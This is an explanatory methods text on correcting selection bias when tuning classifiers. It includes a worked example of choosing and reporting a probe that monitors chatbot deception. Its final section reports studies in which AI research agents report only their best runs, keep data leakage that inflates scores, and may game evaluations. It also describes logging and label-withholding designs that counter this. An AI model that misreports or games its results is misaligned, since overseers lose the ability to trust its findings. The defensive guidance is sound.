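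Neither of the large 2026 experiments tested a search that builds new candidates from earlier scores. The EEG study that kept adjusting its best set of weights did, and its average AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63 on shuffled labels. The reassuring results of the large experiments therefore should not be applied to months of adjustment by hand.

Whether a given amount of inflation matters depends on the claim. An extra 0.12 points is too little to affect a judgment about whether a CIFAR-10 network works, but the networks ranked fourth to sixth in that experiment were only 0.16 points apart. A 0.1-point improvement over one of them could be due entirely to selection. Roth points out that a classifier may also have to reach a fixed standard before a hospital can use it. In that case, inflation matters even if it leaves the ranking unchanged, because the best classifier may still fall short of the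 standard.

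## Which validation designs correct for the selection?

A hospital that requires 75% accuracy would accept the laboratory's classifier because its reported accuracy is 78%, although the true figure is 70%. A permutation test does not correct the reported score, so the laboratory needs an accuracy estimate that is not inflated by the choice of recipe. Several validation designs provide one, and they differ in how many samples and how much computing they need.

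### An untouched test set

The simplest design is to set some samples aside before the search begins. The chemists might use 70 of their 100 samples for development, pick a recipe by cross-validation, fit it to all 70 and score it once on the other 30. Those 30 samples did not influence the choice, so the score is right on average, however many recipes the chemists tried.

The drawback is that a test score from 30 samples is noisy. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 8.4 points, so the score could easily be 60% or 80%. In a single study, it may be further from the truth than the inflated 78%, but averaging over many studies reduces this noise but not the inflation. Reducing the 95% margin of error to five points would take about 320 test samples.

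Setting samples aside also leaves fewer for development, which makes the choice of recipe less reliable and the classifier weaker. After the test, the chemists can refit the chosen recipe to all 100 samples. They would have no data left to test the refitted classifier, but it should be slightly better than the one they tested.

An untouched test set also gives a valid confidence interval, but the winning score from a search does not. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated searches that keep the highest of many noisy estimates and put an ordinary 90% interval around it. When all the candidates were equally good, the interval contained the winner's true value in less than 1% of 2,000 simulated data sets. With a strong signal, the interval contained it in 89%.

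A Bonferroni correction widens the interval to allow for the number of candidates, but the interval can still miss the winner's true value too often when the best candidate doesn't win. In a simulation where one candidate was truly better than the rest, the widened 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when another candidate won. An interval calculated from an untouched test set is equally reliable whichever candidate wins.

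A validation design fails to correct for selection if the test score influences any choice. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon describe how this happened in the paper that introduced the shrunken centroids classifier, where the amount of shrinkage was chosen by looking at the cross-validated error and the test error together.

### Nested cross-validation

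Nested cross-validation uses every sample for testing without letting it influence the choice of the classifier that it tests. Suppose the chemists compare 20 recipes, with five outer folds and five inner folds:

1. Divide the 100 samples into five outer folds of 20, and set the first fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining 80 samples into five inner folds of 16. Fit each recipe to four inner folds, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every inner fold has served for scoring. This takes 100 fits.
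3. Pick the recipe with the best average inner score and fit it to all 80 samples, which takes one more fit.
4. Score this classifier on the 20 samples set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other outer folds, and average the five outer scores.
6. Run the same search on all 100 samples to produce the classifier for actual use. This takes another 101 fits.

The total is 606 fits, compared with 101 for an ordinary cross-validated search. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) uses one fewer inner fold than outer folds. With K outer folds and C candidates, this takes K²C + K + 1 fits, or 506 here.

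The results might look like this:

| Outer fold set aside | Recipe chosen | Best inner score | Outer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 79% | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 78% | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 80% | 65% |
| 4 | 7 | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 79% | 60% |
| Average | | 78% | 70% |

The chemists should report the 70%, not the 78%.

The 70% estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, performs when it has 80 samples to learn from, rather than how well any one of the five classifiers performs. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that students often ask which of the classifiers fitted during cross-validation they should keep. None of them is kept, because the classifier for use is the one trained on all 100 samples in step 6. Since it learns from more data, the 70% usually slightly underestimates its performance.

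Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, illustrate how scoring a classifier differs from scoring the procedure that selects it. Two researchers might search the same setting, one trying 3 values and the other 17, and still select the same final classifier. Their nested cross-validation scores would generally differ, because the two searches can choose different values in the outer folds.

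The outer folds can lead to different recipes because each search leaves out a different 20 samples. When several recipes are almost equally good, a few samples can determine which one scores highest. The data therefore cannot show which recipe is best, but the 70% is still valid because it already includes the effect of an unstable choice. The chemists cannot report the 80% from the fourth fold, because picking the best fold would be another selection.

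If the chemists change the list of recipes after seeing the 70% and rerun everything until the score improves, the nested score becomes inflated too.

### Varma and Simon's simulations

Varma and Simon measured the inflation and tested whether nested cross-validation removed it. They simulated at least 1,000 gene data sets, each with 20 samples from each of two classes and 6,000 measurements per sample. In the null data, the classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. For each data set, they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, then measured its true error on 20,000 fresh samples.

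One classifier was shrunken centroids, for which ten-fold cross-validation chose how far to move each class's average profile towards the overall average. The other was a support vector machine that used three genes. Leave-one-out cross-validation chose its two settings, with the genes reselected each time a sample was left out, so label leakage did not affect the result.

| Null data | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
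|---|---|---|
| Average lowest cross-validated error | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Average true error | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Data sets with a cross-validated error below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

The abstract gives the last figure for the support vector machine as 38% instead of 22.2%. The lower figure is more plausible because the paper also reports that the cross-validated error was more than 20 points too low in 25.3% of the data sets.

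Varma and Simon simulated nested cross-validation, leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop. For shrunken centroids on null data, the nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. For the support vector machine, they used data in which ten of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes. The nested estimate averaged 35.3% and the true error 32.0%. Nesting removed the optimistic bias but left a smaller pessimistic one.

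Varma and Simon attribute the remaining error to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but leaving out one sample at a time is a more likely cause. The smaller training set cannot explain the result on null data, where the true error is 50% regardless of the number of training samples. When one sample is left out, its class has 19 training samples and the other class has 20. The average profile of its class is therefore slightly noisier and tends to lie slightly further from the sample. Tsamardinos and colleagues recommend limiting the number of folds so that each keeps roughly the same class proportions as the full data set.

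### When tuning makes the classifier worse

A search can also choose a worse classifier by adapting to chance patterns in the development data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 examples each. A program adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error, on average, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

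They then compared two versions of a kernel ridge regression classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. One version used a single setting for measuring distance between examples, and the other used a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can match the simple one by giving every feature the same setting, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice, it had a significantly lower test error on only one data set, and the simple version did significantly better on most. On the heart disease data, the extra settings improved the score used for tuning but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

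Nested cross-validation would not have prevented this damage, but its outer score would have reflected it. Cawley and Talbot suggest reducing the damage by tuning fewer settings, penalising extreme values, stopping the search early or averaging over several settings.

### How a biased protocol distorts comparisons

Cawley and Talbot also examined a shortcut that many researchers had used on these 13 benchmarks. Each benchmark comes with up to 100 divisions into training and test data. The shortcut tunes a classifier on the first five training sets, then uses the median value of each setting for every division. The correct protocol tunes the classifier separately on each training set.

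Under the correct protocol, kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and a Gaussian process classifier performed about equally well, with average ranks between 1.9 and 2.1. When Cawley and Talbot used the shortcut for kernel ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.2 and the difference became statistically significant. On the heart disease data, the shortcut lowered kernel ridge regression's error by 1.0 point, whereas the three classifiers differed by 0.14 points under the correct protocol.

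Using the same shortcut for every classifier would not make the comparison fair, because it helps some classifiers more than others. On the heart disease data, it lowered the Gaussian process classifier's error by only 0.3 points. On five of the 13 data sets, it favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than the Gaussian process classifier. In another experiment, it helped most when tuning was least reliable, so it can hide how poor a tuning method is.

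Part of the shortcut's advantage comes from reusing examples, because some of those used for tuning later appear in test sets. But the shortcut also lowered the error on simulated data with no overlap between tuning and test examples, because the median of five settings is less noisy than a setting chosen from one sample. The classifiers really were better, but the results were misleading because someone with a single training set could not have obtained those settings.

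Another common practice is to tune a classifier on all the data, fix the settings, and then cross-validate it on newly drawn folds. For kernel ridge regression, which had only two settings to tune, this gave a lower error estimate than nested cross-validation on all 13 data sets. The difference was about 0.2 points on a typical data set and 1.2 points on the breast cancer data. As in the EEG searches, drawing new folds did not remove the bias.

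### Repeating nested cross-validation

A nested score also depends on how the samples happen to fall into folds. Krstajic and colleagues repeated nested cross-validation 50 times on data sets of chemical compounds, using a new random division each time. In one data set, the task was to predict whether each of 79 compounds could pass from the blood into the brain. The nested error ranged from about 13% to 23% across the 50 divisions.

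The chosen settings also varied. In 50 ordinary cross-validations of a partial least squares model that predicted toxicity, the best number of latent variables ranged from 10 to 15, and 13 was best most often (23 times). Krstajic and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both the inner search and the outer test, and reporting the lowest and highest nested errors along with the average.

They interpret 13% to 23% as the range in which the model's true error may lie. However, all 50 runs used the same 79 compounds, so the range reflects only how the compounds were divided into folds. It does not show how much the result would change with 79 different compounds. If the true error is 17%, the standard error on 79 compounds is about four points, and more repetitions cannot reduce it. The range also tends to widen with more repetitions, which a confidence interval should not do.

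Repeating the split also matters when comparing methods. Cawley and Talbot found that the Gaussian process classifier beat kernel logistic regression on 64 of 100 splits of one benchmark and lost on the other 36, so a single split could have favored either method.

The amount of computation grows quickly. For each combination of method and data set, Krstajic and colleagues ran 500 complete searches, each with 50 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. That makes 250,000 rounds of training, each covering every setting under comparison. They argued in 2014 that cloud computing had made this practical and that substitutes that need less computation were no longer justified. Their argument is reasonable for a linear model that takes a fraction of a second to fit, but not for a neural network that takes hours.

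### Bootstrapping the held-out predictions

An ordinary cross-validated search already produces a held-out prediction from every candidate for every sample. Tsamardinos and colleagues use these predictions to correct the winner's score without fitting anything new. For the laboratory, the method would work as follows:

1. Cross-validate all 20 recipes and store their held-out predictions in a table with 100 rows, one per sample, and 20 columns, one per recipe.
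2. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement. Some rows will appear several times, and about 37 will not appear at all.
3. Find the recipe with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that recipe on the rows that were not drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

In each repetition, the laboratory chooses a winner on some samples and scores it on others, so a lucky result during selection does not inflate the score. This still takes only 101 fits, and the spread of the 1,000 scores gives a confidence interval.

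In simulations with 20 to 1,000 samples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, the winner's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimate was lower than the nested one by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 samples. It is probably pessimistic because the drawn rows include only about 63% of the samples, so they identify the best candidate less reliably than the full table.

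The team also tested the method on nine real data sets, searching over 610 candidates. They ran the search on small subsets and measured the winner's true AUROC on the 70% of each data set that they had held back. With 100 samples or fewer, the uncorrected score was too high. The bootstrap and nested estimates both had low bias, although results varied between data sets. With 40 samples, the nested cross-validation estimate was about 0.03 too high on two of them.

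Calculating AUROC from the table combines outputs from classifiers fitted in different folds, so those outputs must be on the same scale. The method repeats only the final choice among the columns. If the chemists used early scores to design later recipes, the whole table is already adapted to these samples, and redrawing its rows cannot correct for that.

Tsamardinos and colleagues also propose speeding up the search by dropping candidates that are clearly scoring worse than others after a few folds. With 500 samples, this typically cut the number of fits by a factor of two to five, with little loss of performance. With 100 or fewer, it sometimes dropped good candidates too early, and the final classifier's performance fell by up to 9%.

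### Adjusting the minimum error

Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed an even simpler correction, which treats each fold as a small example of the selection problem. For each fold, the researcher compares the overall winner's error with the lowest error that any candidate achieved on that fold. The average difference over the K folds estimates how much choosing the winner lowered the error:

correction = (1/K) × Σ (winner's error on fold k − lowest error on fold k)

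adjusted error = winner's cross-validated error + correction

If the laboratory's selected recipe has an error of 22% and the lowest error on each fold averages 15%, the correction is the difference of seven points, which is added to the 22% to give an adjusted error of 29%.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried this on measurements of 4,718 genes in 128 tissue samples, some from tumours of the central nervous system and the rest healthy. They used half the samples for the search and the other half for testing. The lowest cross-validated error was 4.7%, the adjusted error was 7.4% and the test error was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the adjusted error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

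The correction is less reliable when the folds are small. In simulated data with 40 samples and no signal, each of ten folds has only four samples. Some candidate will often get all four right by luck, which makes the correction too large. For k-nearest neighbours, it raised the estimated error from 43.0% to 57.7%, although the true error was 50%. With five folds, the corrected estimate was 52.4%.

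Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the adjusted error is always between the original error and twice that error. With one sample per fold and many candidates, the formula could turn an error of 70% into an impossible 140%. If the winner's error is close to zero, the formula hardly changes it, even when the low error is mostly luck. In their simulations, the adjusted result was too optimistic with 20 or 40 samples and too pessimistic with 60 or more, so they advise against using the method.

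### A holdout set for repeated use

All these designs require researchers to define the search in advance or to leave the test set alone until the end. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a way to consult the same held-out data repeatedly, even when each question depends on earlier answers. Researchers can use the training data freely but can access the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout.

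The researcher submits a query, such as the accuracy of a new classifier. The program calculates the answer on both the training and holdout sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, the program returns the training answer. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

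Suppose the threshold is four points and the noise is small. If a classifier gets 72% on the training set and 70% on the holdout set, the program returns 72%, and the researcher learns only that the two figures are close. If the training accuracy is 90% instead, the program returns roughly 70%, and the researcher learns that the classifier has overfitted.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. A program M is ε-differentially private if replacing one example in a data set S, to give S′, changes the probability of any set of outputs O by at most a factor of e^ε:

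Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O]

If a researcher sees the holdout set only through a program's answers, and no single example has much influence on those answers, the researcher cannot easily use them to build a classifier that fits the set's chance features. Dwork and colleagues prove that when a holdout set of n examples is used this way, the probability that a chosen classifier's holdout accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²n).

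They tested Thresholdout on data with no signal. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with random labels and 10,000 random features. A simulated analyst picked the features most correlated with the labels in the training set, kept those with a similar correlation in the holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 features selected, the ordinary holdout accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Combining the features added up many small chance advantages, as in the vote of 50 guessing classifiers described earlier.

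When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed within the four-point threshold of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. These results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee does not cover them because the program used a smaller threshold and a different kind of noise than the proof requires.

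The guarantee helps little with small data sets. With 10,000 holdout examples, the formula limits the probability of a gap above four points to less than one in a million. With 100 examples, the limit for the same gap is above 1, so it rules out nothing. The limit falls to 5% only for gaps of 22 points or more, and the noise in the answers would add further error. Flexible classifiers may also fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every query about them would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget.

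### Choosing a design

The table assumes a search over 20 candidates with five folds. The reusable holdout needs only one fit per candidate because it does not use cross-validation.

| Design | Fits | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched test set | 101 | Several hundred samples are available for testing alone | Noisy when small, and good for one use only |
| Nested cross-validation | 606 | The data set is small and a program can repeat the whole search | Does not correct for choices made outside the program |
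| Nested cross-validation, repeated ten times | 5,151 | The score changes noticeably with the division into folds | Cannot reduce the noise from having few samples |
| Bootstrap of held-out predictions | 101 | The list of candidates is fixed and each one is slow to fit | Somewhat pessimistic in very small samples |
| Adjusted minimum error | 101 | A rough check is enough and every fold is large | Unreliable with small folds |
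| Reusable holdout | 20 | Thousands of held-out examples are available and the search will take many rounds | Gives noisy answers and stops when the budget runs out |

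## How should a study that selects a probe or monitor be run and reported?

A study with 1,000 labelled examples usually has enough data to set some aside as an untouched test set. Suppose a team wants a monitor that flags conversations in which a chatbot misleads its user. The chatbot runs on a language model with 80 layers, such as Llama-3.3-70B, and the monitor will be a linear probe. The team has 100 conversations from each of ten sources, and 25 of every 100 are misleading.

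The team plans to try all 80 layers with three pooling rules (the average over all tokens, the average over the chatbot's last reply, and the final token alone) and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). That makes 80 × 3 × 4 = 960 candidates.

### From the split to the test score

1. Before fitting anything, draw six sources at random for development and set the other four aside as the test set. The development data then contain 150 misleading and 450 ordinary conversations, and the test set contains 100 and 300.
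2. Write down the 960 candidates and the rule for choosing among them, here the highest AUROC averaged over held-out sources.
3. Fit each candidate to five development sources and calculate its AUROC on the sixth. Repeat this with each of the other five sources held out, which makes 5,760 fits in all.
4. Fit the winning candidate to all 600 development conversations, and use development data to set the threshold for raising an alarm.
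5. Run a random-label control over the whole search.
6. Save the probe's weights, pooling rule and threshold in a dated file, and change nothing after that.
7. Score the saved probe once on the test set.

The team splits by source because conversations from one source tend to share topics, templates and writing style, which a probe could learn to recognise. Each source also needs both kinds of conversation, so that recognising the source doesn't give away the label. A team with too few sources for a separate test set can use nested cross-validation, leaving out whole sources in the outer folds.

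The control is a selection-aware permutation test that shuffles the labels within each development source and repeats step 3 after each shuffle. Running the language model is the slow part, but it happens only once because the activations do not depend on the labels. The pooled activations for all 1,000 conversations take up about four gigabytes at two bytes per number. With 199 shuffles, the control and the original search together need about 1.15 million fits, or 32 hours on one processor at a tenth of a second per fit.

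The team should run the random-label control before scoring the selected probe on the test set. If the search scores no better with the real labels than with random ones, the team can save the test set for a better probe. If the probe is a neural network large enough to memorise words, the team should also add a control task.

Suppose the winning candidate reads layer 41 and has an average AUROC of 0.91 on the held-out development sources. When the labels are shuffled, the best AUROC among the 960 candidates has a median of 0.54 and a 95th percentile of 0.58 across shuffles. No shuffle produces a score as high as 0.91, so p is 1/200, or 0.005. Another 60 candidates score within 0.01 of the winner, so the team has no grounds for claiming that layer 41 is special.

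The AUROC on the test set is 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.92. The drop of 0.04 can't all be attributed to selection inflation. If the candidates' errors had a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of 960 would add at most about 0.02. The rest could come from harder test sources or from noise in the test score, which has a standard error of 0.024. The team should report both scores, with 0.87 as the result.

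### When the result disappoints

If the test AUROC had been 0.74, the team would want to look at the test results again. Breaking them down by source might show that the probe fails on one source with very long conversations. That could help the team design the next probe, although the AUROC for a single source with 25 misleading conversations is noisy (the standard error is about 0.05 at an AUROC of 0.87).

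If the team then switches to another pooling rule and gets 0.80 on the same 400 conversations, the 0.80 is only a selection score. The team needs to test the revised probe on new conversations, preferably from sources it has not used before.

The team should publish the 0.74 even if it tests the second probe on fresh data. Suppose both probes have a true AUROC of 0.87, and the team tests the second only if the first scores below 0.87. If it then reports only the second score, the published AUROC will be about 0.01 too high on average. Each test is unbiased by itself, but the team keeps first scores that are too high and replaces those that are too low.

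Programming errors should be reported just as openly. A team that finds it read activations from the wrong layer should fix the mistake and rerun the test. But people look harder for mistakes after a bad score than after a good one, so publishing the scores from before and after the fix, with the reason for it, lets readers judge whether the correction was sound.

A team that expects to need a second attempt can use two of the four test sources for the first and leave the other two untouched until the second. Each test would then contain only 50 misleading conversations, and its standard error would rise from 0.024 to about 0.034.

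### The alarm threshold is another choice

The monitor also needs a threshold for raising alarms. Suppose the team will accept false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. It takes the winning candidate's held-out scores for the 450 ordinary development conversations and sets the lowest threshold that flags no more than four of them. This threshold is uncertain because it depends on a handful of conversations. It also may not be quite right for the final probe, since the held-out scores came from six probes, each trained on less data.

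If the team tried to correct for this by setting the threshold on the test set, it would understate the false-alarm rate and overstate the detection rate, which is the share of misleading conversations flagged. Suppose it lowered the threshold as far as it could while flagging only three of the 300 ordinary test conversations. The measured false-alarm rate would be 1%, but the true rate would average 4/301, or 1.3%. If scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 detects 23% of misleading conversations at a true false-alarm rate of 1%. With the threshold set on the test set, the reported detection rate would average about 26%.

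Choosing the threshold that gives the largest gap between the detection and false-alarm rates can make a useless probe look informative. On 100 misleading and 300 ordinary test conversations, this maximum gap would average about seven percentage points for a probe whose scores were unrelated to the labels.

Suppose the probe, with its threshold frozen, flags 24 of the 100 misleading test conversations and three of the 300 ordinary ones. The detection rate is 24%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%. The false-alarm rate is 1%, but because it is based on only three events, its exact binomial interval is wide, from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For a service with a million ordinary conversations a day, that range corresponds to between 2,000 and 29,000 false alarms daily. Even with no false alarms in 300 conversations, the interval's upper limit would be 1.2%.

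If the probe had flagged nine of the 300, the team should report 3% and leave the threshold unchanged. It would be better to collect a larger sample of ordinary conversations, which are usually easier to collect than misleading ones. A sample of about 1,600 would reduce the margin of error around a 1% rate to half a percentage point.

These intervals treat the conversations as independent. If all three false alarms came from one source, the rate in a new source could easily fall outside the interval. Publishing the counts for each source shows whether the false alarms were concentrated in this way.

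Choosing among the 960 candidates by detection rate at 1% false alarms would be much noisier than choosing by AUROC, because each candidate's threshold would depend on only its four or five highest-scoring ordinary conversations.

### Borrowing settings from another model

A team can avoid part of the search by using settings already chosen on a different language model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with four types of probe for detecting statements that a model believes to be false. They searched on the activations of one model, Qwen3.5-397B, trying two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights in training), four learning rates, two schedules for changing the rate and two levels of weight decay. That gives 32 combinations, or 16 for the linear probes, which could use only one of the optimisers.

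They trained each combination on 152,980 texts, scored it on 5,000 others at four points during training, and kept its lowest loss. Counting those checkpoints, each search covered 128 candidates, or 64 for the linear probes. They then used the winning settings for all the other models.

To check this decision, they repeated the search on two more models, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. In seven of the eight pairs of model and probe type, the borrowed settings ranked first or second and gave an AUROC at most 0.0003 below that of the model's own best settings. The exception was a group of small neural networks, one per layer, on Kimi K3, where the borrowed settings ranked sixth of 32 and gave an AUROC of 0.917 instead of 0.946.

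With 5,000 validation texts, that loss is far too large to be explained by luck in picking the best combination, so borrowing settings can occasionally produce a noticeably worse probe. The check is good evidence that the settings carry over between models, but it used the same collection of texts throughout, so it does not test whether they carry over to new kinds of text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also avoided choosing a single best layer. Their probes read six layers at fixed depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. For two of the probe types, a rule based on training loss could have dropped a layer, but every layer passed.

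The team did use evaluation data to choose a question about the AI agent's behaviour, which they added with a ready-made answer before reading the agent's activations. They compared three questions in two test environments. In BashArena, they adopted the question that asked about a hidden side task, which raised AUROC by up to 0.12 over the question they used in the other environment. The BashArena scores therefore partly reflect this selection, although the team publishes the comparison for all three questions. They also label thresholds "in-sample" where they set them and measured detection on the same agent actions.

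### When an AI agent runs the search

An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can try hundreds of analyses without anyone counting them. At one evaluation a minute, a 12-hour run produces 720 scores. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* warns that such agents make it easy to keep revising an analysis until it supports a publishable claim.

The search may also favor flawed solutions. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) describes an October study of 220 data-science tasks in which most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as data leakage or improper validation. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher reported accuracy. Stronger models and more elaborate software around them did not solve the problem. SnipVote publishes AI-written summaries of papers, and this one doesn't give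 the exact failure rate or say how strongly leakage was linked to accuracy.

*LeakBench* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents that build clinical prediction models. The agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed its audit for leakage, the use of information that doctors would not yet have when they needed the prediction. For instance, agents working with hospital records used the length of a patient's stay. One language model scored 0.28 on AUPRC, a measure suited to rare outcomes, but only 0.14 without leakage. An agent that keeps whatever raises the score will tend to keep leaking variables, so the best score from its many attempts may be inflated by leakage as well as by chance.

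Agents may also leave the search out of their reports. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah and colleagues tested two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The systems sometimes ran an experiment several times and reported only the best result. Shah's team calls for logs of what an agent tried, what failed and what it reported.

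A log of every experiment is better evidence of how a study was run than the finished paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analysed 540 verdicts on papers written by AI research agents. The papers failed 38% of checks on whether their numbers could be traced to the underlying work, but only 5% of checks for selective reporting. The 5% figure may be too low, because a judge cannot detect an experiment that the agent ran but never saved.

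A log can be complete only if the agent cannot calculate the relevant scores itself. The team in the example could give its agent the labels for four development sources and withhold them for the other two. To score a candidate on those two, the agent would send the candidate's predictions to a separate program, which would return the AUROC and record the request. The log would then show how many candidates were scored for selection. The agent could still run any number of unlogged cross-validations on the first four sources, but these would not inflate scores on the other two.

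The agent should have no access to the four test sources or to any files that contain their labels. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent doing the search has no access to the test set, a separate agent calculates the final score with standard code, and a third inspects the record of the search for attempts to game the evaluation. *AdaPRA* (2026) instructs its auditing agent to accept a cross-validated score only if it can reproduce that score from the saved held-out predictions and the true labels.

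Separating agents from the grading of their work appears affordable for coding tasks. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to a system designed to do this. AI agents did the conversions at a median cost of about $10 per task, not counting the cost of the agents that coordinated the work or of some later revisions.

Hiding the labels does not help if the agent builds the answer into the data, and someone has to read the code to catch this mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that generated artificial signals from a template for each class, then fitted the same kind of template to the noisy signals as a preprocessing step. That step recovered the numbers that defined the classes, and accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%. The agent took the improvement as confirmation of a published result.

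A random-label control can also include the agent. The simplest version gives the agent shuffled labels and the same instructions, budget and access to scores as in the real search. Each shuffle requires a complete run, so a team may only manage a few. The agent might also notice that nothing works and stop early. The shuffled search would then be smaller than the real one, and the control would underestimate the inflation. The team can check the log for this too. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) proposes a related screen that uses perturbations to check whether an agent can tell signal from noise.

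### What to report

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated medicine's guideline for reporting prediction models to cover machine learning. It has a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, and a separate checklist for abstracts. A study of a chatbot monitor falls outside its clinical scope, but the team can follow its principle of complete, accurate and transparent reporting by describing the search as fully as the winning probe.

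| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 960: 80 layers, three pooling rules, four regularisation strengths |
| Data used to choose | 600 conversations from six sources, holding out one source at a time; the same data set the threshold |
| All candidates' scores | A file with 960 average AUROCs; 60 other candidates within 0.01 of the winner |
| Winner's selection and test scores | AUROC 0.91 in selection, 0.87 on four untouched sources, scored once |
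| Random-label control | Best of 960 on shuffled labels: median 0.54, 95th percentile 0.58; p = 0.005 from 199 shufflings |
| Intervals for the test results | AUROC 0.82 to 0.92; detection 24 of 100 (16% to 34%); false alarms 3 of 300 (0.2% to 2.9%) |
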